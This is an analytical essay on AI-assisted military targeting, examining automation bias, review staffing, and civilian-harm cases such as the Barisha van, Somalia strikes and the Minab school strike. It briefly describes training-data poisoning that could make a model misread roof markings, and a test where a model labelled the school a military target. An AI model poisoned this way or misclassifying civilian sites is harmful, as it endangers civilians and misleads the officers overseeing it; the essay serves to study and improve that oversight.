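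People are warier of using machines for some kinds of decisions than for others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. One wrote that the system was "useful for intel" but not for advice. Distrusting only the advice offers little protection against false positives, because they usually enter as intelligence. A person who would never let a model decide whether a strike is proportionate may still accept its classification of a building as uninhabited. The study also relied on participants' written accounts of their reasons, which may differ from what swayed them.

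Operators can also cause deaths by trusting a system too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, by contrast, Horowitz and Kahn say that established practice favoured the automated settings. One operator's scepticism will not help much if unit procedure is to follow the machine.

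Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model is wrong about one target in ten and alert reviewers catch 80% of its errors. Undetected errors then make up 2% of the targets reviewed. If a new version is wrong about one in fifty, but reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20% of its errors, the figure is 1.6%, so a fivefold drop in the model's error rate reduces undetected errors by only a fifth.

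These experiments mostly gave people a one-word verdict. A language model can give a page of fluent argument with references, which might make a reviewer more likely to find the weak point or less likely to look for one. The cadets were the participants closest to serving personnel, but they were students in their early twenties. Nobody has published a comparable trial in which experienced targeting officers review a language model's target files, so how often they would miss its errors is unknown.

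### How much time there is for each target

American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, according to press reports that Buzatu cites. That is an average of one strike every 86 seconds, but people could have spent much longer than that on each strike if enough of them worked in parallel.

The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment is

targets per hour × hours per review

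A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour. If each review takes half an hour, 21 people have to be working at once, or about 63 over three eight-hour shifts. Buzatu similarly calculates that reviewing 500 recommendations a day at 15 to 30 minutes each would take 16 to 32 people, not counting commanders, lawyers, technical staff or a second reviewer. She notes that public reports describe no review close to that scale, but accepts that this doesn't prove there was none. Armed forces seldom publish their duty rosters, and a wartime headquarters could surely assign 63 people to review targets.

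The pace was also lower for most of the campaign. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, which 22 people could review at half an hour per target.

Commanders may not assign those people, because saving staff is one of the software's selling points. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working eight hours each had to review 1,000 targets, they would have less than ten minutes for each, enough to read a summary but not to wait for new pictures. Nobody has reported that the review in the Iran war was so thinly staffed. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command until 2025, said more data meant the military needed more people to review and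 approve targets, which suggests the opposite.

Much of the time for review may have come from preparation before the war. Staff can study a fixed site such as an air base for months, and Albergotti's sources described a further human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But Kurilla also said that Central Command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. In American military usage, dynamic targets are generally those found or selected too late for the normal planning cycle. If he meant that, staff could have done much less of the work in advance. He was describing the system's capacity, though, not how many targets in Iran were dynamic.

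Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). His statement describes how quickly software sorts data and does not show whether officers catch its errors. An officer could use the hours saved to examine the target more closely or to move on to the next one. Cooper's emphasis on making decisions faster than the enemy can react suggests some pressure to move on.

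The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* reports that Ukraine's Avengers platform, which uses purpose-built detectors, can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment and other military assets a week, which people then validate. It also questions when such validation becomes a fiction. Spending 15 minutes on each detection would take 3,000 hours, or 75 people working 40 hours a week. Many detections would need far less time, since a glance may be enough to confirm a tank in a field at the front. Whether an analyst can spend two hours on a harder case, such as a van in a village, matters more than the average time.

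### The official position and the September 2026 hearing

Pentagon leaders have consistently said that humans decide. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that AI was not making lethal decisions. Cooper said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool.

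These statements probably describe procedure accurately, and no public evidence shows Maven launching a strike that nobody approved. But they don't establish what the person approving a strike knew, how long that person had to decide, or whether refusal was a realistic option. A general assurance that humans decide also doesn't answer the questions House Democrats asked in their March letter to Hegseth. The letter asked whether and at what point people review AI output and, if AI had identified the Minab school as a target, whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

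On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives in Washington that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They argued that an approval button doesn't prove a person is in control if that person lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. It lists nobody from the Pentagon, so the session didn't test the critics' case against the views of the people who run the reviews.

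The witnesses are right that a signature is weak evidence of careful review, but they have not shown that American reviews are careless. The experiments support one of their points in particular, that people who lack independent evidence often defer to a machine even when they believe the stakes are high. The cadets' results suggest that competent reviewers who can see the evidence for themselves do not always defer.

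Pentagon policy does not define an adequate review. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate" human judgment, which gives little guidance to an officer checking a list of proposed targets. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said in March that a January Pentagon memo had apparently removed the requirement for such judgment, but Lyngaas reported in May that the directive was still in force. Later that month, Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were clearing mines and intercepting missiles, where a person may have only seconds to react. They are a poor guide to reviewing fixed targets such as warehouses, which allow more time for a decision.

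Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that a legal inquiry after a bad strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. This question is narrower than the one the witnesses asked. An officer who had seen a model prove right many times could plausibly meet that standard even after approving a strike based on the model's error.

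Errors that reviewers catch seldom become public. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, a letter that two senior House Democrats sent to President Trump in October mentions a rare exception, a near-miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. The letter describes the incident as a misuse of AI. It would be at least as useful to know who noticed the mistake and what that person had looked at.

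Rejection rates would help show whether reviewers check a system's suggestions or just approve them. If 10% of the suggestions are wrong and reviewers reject only 1% of them, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A higher rejection rate would not prove that the reviews were good, since reviewers might be rejecting correct suggestions, but a very low one would be hard to reconcile with careful checking unless the system was almost always right. The Pentagon has not published Maven's error rate or the rate at which reviewers reject its suggestions.

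## What records of strikes show: Syria, Somalia and the Minab school

Without published error rates, outsiders have to judge Maven's reliability from individual strikes and counts of civilian deaths. The most detailed public records come from Syria, Somalia and Iran. The Syrian and Somali records predate 2020 and concern Maven's detectors, years before anyone added a foundation model.

### The van near Barisha

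On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi, who credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's part in the raid. The attack killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man in their van, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. He says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

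The detector correctly found a vehicle on the road, so a test of the detector would count the van as a true positive. If Barakat's account is accurate, the van was also a false positive for targeting, because the men inside were civilians. The label "vehicle" does not identify the occupants, so people had to judge who they were.

They made the decision very quickly. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the last minute from a confidential military report that NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where American forces had just been fighting. The van turned towards the compound and drove about 165 metres before an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. The road was unlit, and at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.

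The military concluded that the men were a threat because they had not heeded the warning. But few innocent drivers could have stopped in three seconds, so failing to stop was not good evidence of hostility. The pilot also reported secondary explosions, which he took as a sign of weapons, but the military could not establish what had exploded. The military made a similar claim after the Kabul strike two years later and had to withdraw it. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) notes that it found no weapons in Barisha.

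The Pentagon rejected Barakat's account without contacting him. An analyst had recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command found no record of such an annex. The Zomia Center, which advocates for victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. The Pentagon opened a second review, NPR (2024) reported, but never released the results. The public evidence favours Barakat's account, although no independent inquiry has settled the matter.

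Maven's effect is harder to judge. The van was heading towards American troops, who might soon have noticed it without Maven. NPR's account of the military report says troops saw the van but does not mention Maven. Still, the case shows how better detection can lead to more wrongful strikes. If people wrongly judge one vehicle in twenty to be hostile, and a detector raises the number they have to judge from 20 to 40, the expected number of mistakes doubles from one to two, even if the detector itself makes no errors.

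### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's detectors reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, compared strikes in the two years before with those in the two years after. Shabibi wrote up the analysis for Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

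| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths corresponds to the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

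The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the counts are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk to civilians in each strike had stayed the same.

The main confounder is a change in American policy. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules lowered that standard and moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command, according to Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*.

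A drone pilot who also worked as a strike analyst in Somalia said that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, but that the requirements in Africa were looser. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes him as recalling "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". Looser rules could explain both the additional strikes and the additional deaths per strike, even if AI played no part.

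Maven may also have played no part in many of the later strikes. The special operators in Somalia disconnected it at first, and Kraus quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". They found uses for it later, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. A better study would compare strikes made with Maven to strikes made without it, all under the new rules. That would require the military's records, and there were probably too few strikes in the few months between the rule change and Maven's arrival to give a firm answer.

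Shabibi acknowledges most of these problems. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support that conclusion. They are equally poor evidence that Maven caused harm. Maven could have caused harm by helping the military find more targets, which was one of its purposes, but the analysis cannot separate that effect from that of the policy change. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and cited no figures in the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes.

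The analysis also measures civilian deaths rather than false positives, so misidentification could have become less common in Somalia while civilian deaths rose.

### How the Minab school stayed on a target list

The building struck in Minab, in southern Iran, had been in American records for years, so nobody had to detect it, but the records were out of date.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* says that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Just Security adds that the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were blue and pink. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg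 investigation published by the Los Angeles Times and based largely on anonymous officials, reports that a 2018 satellite picture shows a football pitch and play markings.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, so the note never reached the people who chose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that others reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

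The Kabul team misread what it saw. In Minab, at least one person had interpreted the pictures correctly about seven years before the strike, but the military failed to connect that person's conclusion to the entry it contradicted.

CNN reported in July 2026 that both the old database and its replacement flagged records on Iranian targets as out of date and needing a new check. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The White House did not confirm or deny the report.

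Analysts had been updating the records but started with mobile and more threatening targets, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order made sense because a missile launcher can move within the hour. But a building's use can also change, and the school's record had been wrong for about a decade. A recent picture might have been enough to raise doubts. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), which also relays CNN, reports that an image from December 2025 shows many people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

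#### The last days before the war

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Central Command wanted to cripple the Revolutionary Guard's navy early. Staff entered the school site, which was still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such a list and check how each target served the operation's aims. Much of this work took several minutes with Maven.

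In November, Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that cite the school strike. He rejected haste as an excuse, arguing that the military had had months to choose its targets, according to *نماینده همحزب ترامپ*, an article by the Iranian agency Mehr News relaying the Associated Press. Haste may explain why nobody caught the mistake in the last days, but not why the entry had stayed wrong since at least 2019.

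Other checks might still have found the error. American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it here. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

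The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not review the site either. Their work includes mapping the civilian environment around a target, which can identify schools. Hegseth had cut these units by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that commanders had also decided not to involve the specialists in planning. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether they would have questioned this site, especially if they had used the same database.

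### The strike and the death toll

American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons on the morning of 28 February. The Los Angeles Times article reports that two struck the building and its grounds. Just Security describes three, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that interval is right, there may have been time to look at the damage before the second strike, but no public account establishes whether anyone did.

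The missiles were accurate. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that the attack had hit almost all the buildings in the compound with great precision. The base was a lawful target, so the false positive was one building in a mostly correct target.

The strikes also hit a clinic that had been walled off from the base in 2022 or 2023, after the analyst's 2019 note. Even if someone had corrected the school's entry right away, the record of the compound would have been out of date again within a few years.

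Sources disagree about how many people died.

| Source of the count | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 165 |
| Iranian state media, as quoted in July | 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children |
| Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Massie, in November | At least 156, including at least 120 pupils |

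The July figures attributed to state media come from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and Amnesty's come from Straight Arrow News. In March, Fox News reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 total deaths, including teachers and parents. Later reports may therefore have presented an early total of 168 deaths as the number of children killed.

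Massie gives the most detailed breakdown of the dead. According to Mehr News' *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, it included 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to collect their children, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician at the nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. His total and his number of pupils match Amnesty's, so he may have used its count rather than an independent one.

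The United States has not confirmed any death toll. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News in March that only sources tied to the Iranian government had supplied numbers, and that the graves visible in satellite images did not match them. Amnesty and Bloomberg later published lower counts than the Iranian ones, but still put the number of children killed at 120 or more. Bloomberg calls the strike the US military targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

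### What part AI played

In March, Albergotti reported that people were to blame, citing former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign. They said analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite pictures, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed site that people had probably put on a list long before.

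Bloomberg's September account, from officials involved in the investigation, gave AI a larger role. The officials said some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why personnel expected this.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence. It added that there was no evidence that its software was to blame for the strike.

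These accounts conflict less than the headlines about them do. Albergotti's sources explained how the wrong entry got into the database, and Bloomberg's explained why some staff did not check it. People made the original error, and confidence in the software may have helped it go uncorrected. Some outlets overstated the finding. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* opens by saying the US "relied heavily" on AI in preparing the strike, while the officials had described excessive reliance by some personnel.

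If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because no alert appears. Software can cause this problem even when it works as its makers intended, so Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that staff's understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the contract's terms. Just Security had raised the related possibility that passing an old label through an AI system could give it a false appearance of analytical confidence.

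Everyone quoted had some reason to place the blame elsewhere. Palantir was defending its main military product. Officials who stressed the software's role may have been diverting attention from commanders who, according to CNN, had bypassed warnings. Former officers who blamed outdated records may have wanted to protect a programme they had helped to build.

How much the software mattered depends partly on whether the databases' warnings appeared on the screens of people using Maven. If Maven imported the entry without its warning, a user would have seen what looked like an ordinary military target and might reasonably have assumed that someone had checked it. If the warning did appear, trust in the software explains much less, because the software was displaying a reason for doubt. CNN's sources said the warnings were in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which does not make clear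 whether Maven's users saw them.

No public evidence shows that a language model chose the school. Its classification as a military site dates from the years when it was part of the base, long before Claude was added to Maven in 2024. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The Washington Post attributed the suggestions to Maven as a whole. Bloomberg's sources did not specify which part of Maven recommended the site, so a language model might have summarised its file or helped to move it up the list.

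American forces have made the same kind of mistake without such software. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

### Could a model have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The school had had an online presence for years, public maps showed the change, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

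Pictures alone might not have been enough. In Vals AI's test, Claude Opus 5.5 marked this same school as a military target in 69% of trials when asked to find targets. Asking a model whether an existing entry is still correct is a different task. Comparing pictures from 2013 and 2025 would probably make that task easier, because the new wall and entrances would stand out, but nobody has published a test of this.

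Public web data would probably have helped more. A program could compare each target's coordinates with those of schools and clinics on a public map without a language model. A language model could help where the map is incomplete, for example by reading the school's pages in Persian and matching a street address to the building. It could also have connected the analyst's 2019 note to the database entry if the military had given it access to both systems.

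Such a check would raise many false alarms, but each would take up only some staff time. If 150 of the first day's 1,000 targets had a school or clinic nearby, and a person needed ten minutes to resolve each case, the work would take 25 hours, which four people could finish in a day. The number 150 is invented, but a command preparing a war over weeks could have handled even several times as many cases.

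The search could also have been misleading. Zand told Fox News that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard naval personnel. A model that found the Guard's name beside the school's on a web page might have treated the connection as confirming the military entry. Children do not become lawful targets because of their parents' jobs, so the model would have had to interpret the connection as well as find it.

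Finding the school would not have guaranteed a response, since commanders had reportedly already bypassed warnings that their information was old. But those warnings applied to many records at once, so they gave little reason to worry about any one record. A message that a particular building was now a primary school, with a recent photograph attached, would have been much harder to ignore. Palantir has reportedly added checks for inconsistent intelligence to Maven since the strike, which suggests that the company considered such checks possible.

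Kraus quotes a Maven team member who wrote that the ten civilians killed in Kabul would be alive if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That is doubtful, because detectors would have found a car and several people, which the analysts could already see. The case that AI could have prevented the Minab strike is stronger, since the missing fact, that the building was a school, was public, specific and easy to check. A model with current pictures and web access would probably have found the school if someone had asked it what the building was. It is less certain that anyone would have asked, or that commanders in a hurry would have waited for someone to check the answer.

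### The unpublished inquiry

In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon still says the matter is under investigation.

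CNN also reported in July that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes this as a failure to begin the final phase of the investigation, which seems to contradict Bloomberg. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* suggests an explanation. It mentions both the delayed review and a separate investigation that began in March and had already interviewed service members, so the investigation could have been nearly finished while the review had stalled.

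As of late November, the government had not officially stated the causes, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying The Atlantic. Members of Congress have had difficulty finding out more. A 3 March memo barred Pentagon support for congressional visits to Central Command's region without Hegseth's personal approval, and the Pentagon turned down Senator Chris Murphy's request to visit the command's headquarters in Qatar.

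Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. Satellite pictures independently confirm that the site had changed and when. The 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the reliance on Maven are known only from officials' accounts, which outsiders cannot check against the documents.

### The legal findings and the American response

Just Security published its legal analysis when only preliminary findings were public. It argued that striking the school was, on its face, a violation of the rule of distinction, although the American view excuses a reasonable, good-faith mistake. It also considered the failure to verify the target a violation of Article 57, because the school was a fixed building and unclassified pictures showed its civilian use.

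The analysis was more tentative about calling the strike a war crime. The crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The analysis described dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge, since prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. It also described commanders as unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The warnings described in CNN's later report do not quite meet that condition, because they concerned the age of the records and did not identify the school.

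In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike the same day killed 22 people. The mission said American forces had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

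The two assessments differ partly because they consider different crimes. The mission concluded that the attackers had failed so badly to distinguish civilians from military targets that the attack was indiscriminate. It did not have to find that anyone had set out to hit a school. The mission also applied a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", than a criminal court would, and its report is not binding. Neither assessment depends on whether a person or a program recommended the target.

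The White House rejected the report. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon declined to comment.

President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* reports that in June he said that "mistakes are made" and that war is nasty. In July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. At a hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Admiral Brad Cooper that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it still had to investigate how to prevent them.

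Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. Satellite pictures show a wall between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school. Even without the wall, being on a military base would not by itself have made the school a lawful target, and the planners would still have had to check what the building was used for that morning.

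## Proposed remedies and limits on use

The proposed remedies address different causes of false positives, and the cheapest ones do not involve the model. For example, a planner who needs to know what a building is currently used for may get more help from a recent photograph than from a better model.

### Connecting and dating the records

The outdated entry behind the Minab strike is a reason to link the military's databases, record when someone last checked each entry, and compare entries with public maps and fresh imagery. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database, and that in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing faults in the system. Some targeting experts want software to compare entries with services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person.

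The age of a record is more useful if someone also estimates how quickly the place can change. If a site has a constant rate h per year of changing its use, the chance that an entry is still right after t years is

e^(−ht)

If h is 0.02, a ten-year-old entry for a building has about an 82% chance of being right, and about 90 of 500 such entries would be wrong. A field headquarters that moves once a month on average has an h of 12, so a two-month-old entry has about a 14% chance of being right. A single age limit for all records would therefore be too strict for runways or too loose for headquarters.

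Nobody has published a trial of such checks on a real target list. They would not have helped in Kabul, where the target was a moving car with no entry to check. Public maps are also likely to be least complete in poor and rural places, and an armed group could label its barracks a clinic. If a mismatch only triggers a human review, a false label takes up the reviewer's time but does not protect the barracks.

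Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old records before the Minab strike, so a warning may be too weak. Software could instead keep an expired entry off the strike list until a named officer renews it. That would slow targeting, and an officer in a hurry could still renew the entry without checking it.

### Palantir's added checks

After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. The tools look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed, according to a Bloomberg source quoted by Hindustan Times. Searching for evidence against a strike counteracts confirmation bias.

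There are no public figures on how many incorrect target-list entries the tools find. If the tools don't flag an entry, an officer can't tell whether it is sound or the tools lacked the relevant document. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch old intelligence even before these tools existed, and they may now check less themselves. A command could test both the tools and the staff by planting 100 entries known to be wrong in a practice target list, then counting how many the tools flag and how many of the rest the staff catch.

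### Fine-tuning on military data

Fine-tuning mainly addresses distribution shift in the input images, such as that caused by thermal imagery or unfamiliar vehicles. Published results are encouraging for some tasks, such as counting people in thermal scenes, but not for locating objects in radar images.

Training on classified reports could also help a model process analysts' phrasing and abbreviations. But military files contain the military's mistakes. If the men killed in the van near Barisha were farm labourers, the Pentagon's file would train a model on a false positive labelled as a correct identification. Files about past targets also come from places where analysts expected to find an enemy, so a model trained on them may overestimate how common targets are.

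A fine-tuned model still depends just as much on the evidence it receives. A model that recognises every kind of launcher would still be misled by an old database entry if that entry were its only evidence. Developers would also have to repeat the fine-tuning, and the tests that follow it, for each new base model.

### Traceability and military-only models

Khlaaf and colleagues recommend requiring traceability for all military AI. They worry mainly about sabotage. Attackers can plant malicious examples in data collected from the web, and people hired to rate a model's answers can skew its behaviour. A model corrupted this way might treat a particular roof marking as a sign of a weapons store.

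Research cited in the paper shows that poisoning training data is practical, but no public evidence links it to a mistaken strike. Traceability would help investigators find every model trained on a bad dataset, but it would do little to prevent a model from misreading an image that no one has tampered with.

The paper recommends assessing whether military-only models can be built without commercial sources and whether they would be more accurate. But it says such models "would not remediate against the inaccuracies" of neural networks, or stop attackers from extracting information by studying a model's outputs. The case for separating military models from commercial ones is therefore mainly about security.

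A military-only model could produce more false positives. Its training data might include thousands of launchers but very few grain trailers, weddings or schools, unless the military deliberately collected material on civilian life. Its developers would also have to match the size of commercial datasets or manage with much less data. A possible compromise is to start from an open model with well-documented training data, such as Apertus, and accept that it may be less capable than the best commercial models.

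### Abstention and calibrated uncertainty

Developers can let a model abstain when the evidence is poor. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 buildings and gets 80 wrong. If it abstains on the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, and 50 of the errors are among them, the error rate on the other 800 falls from 8% to under 4%. An analyst then has 200 hard cases to examine. But if the confidence scores are unrelated to the errors, those 200 buildings will contain only about 16 errors and the rate will stay at 8%.

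Current models' hallucination rates are uncertain. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites results from the HalluLens benchmark, in which models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions and invented answers up to 94% of the time when asked about things that do not exist. The benchmark dates from 2025, so the best current models probably do better. Its questions about nonexistent things are still a good model for a test of targeting software, because an officer might similarly ask which unit occupies a compound that is actually empty.

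Calibration can fail when conditions change, as it did in the Air Force's missile-detection experiment. The software should at least distinguish between insufficient evidence, no target found and a refusal to answer.

### Testing a narrow claim

Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to test military AI against a "scoped and falsifiable claim", as engineers do for other safety-critical systems. "The model improves targeting" is too vague to fail a test. A better claim would be that fewer than 1 in 200 of the buildings the model marks as military are civilian when it analyzes daylight satellite images of fixed sites in southern Iran taken within the past 30 days.

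A tester could check a random sample of the marked buildings. Finding no civilian buildings among 598 would support the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 200 with 95% confidence, because a model with an error rate of 1 in 200 would have only a 5% chance of passing. If the tester allowed one error, the sample would have to include about 950 buildings.

Passing this test would not justify using the model on drone video at night, or in another country. That restriction is awkward for a general-purpose model, which is attractive mainly because people can ask it anything. The claim would also have to specify the standard wording of the request. Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the September hearing, said small changes in input can substantially change the output of statistical AI. A test should therefore include reworded requests and slightly altered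 images.

### What an adequate test would report

Many tests use similar numbers of positive and negative examples, which makes precision look much better than it would be in the field. Suppose a test includes 500 military and 500 civilian buildings, and the model labels 475 of the military buildings and 25 of the civilian ones as military. Its precision is 95%. In a district where one building in 50 is military, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate give a precision of about 28%. With only 25 errors to estimate from, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 3.4% to 7.3%, which would put precision from 36% down to 21%. Test reports should give precision at several realistic base rates, with a range for each.

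It should also separate the results by weather, region and sensor. The invented figures below assume equal numbers of pictures of each kind and the same base rate of one in 50.

| Pictures | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, clear day | 95% | 1% | 66% |
| Satellite, haze | 85% | 3% | 37% |
| Drone, thermal, night | 80% | 8% | 17% |
| All together | 87% | 4% | 31% |

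An officer who knew only the combined figure of 31% would trust the model too little on clear days and far too much at night.

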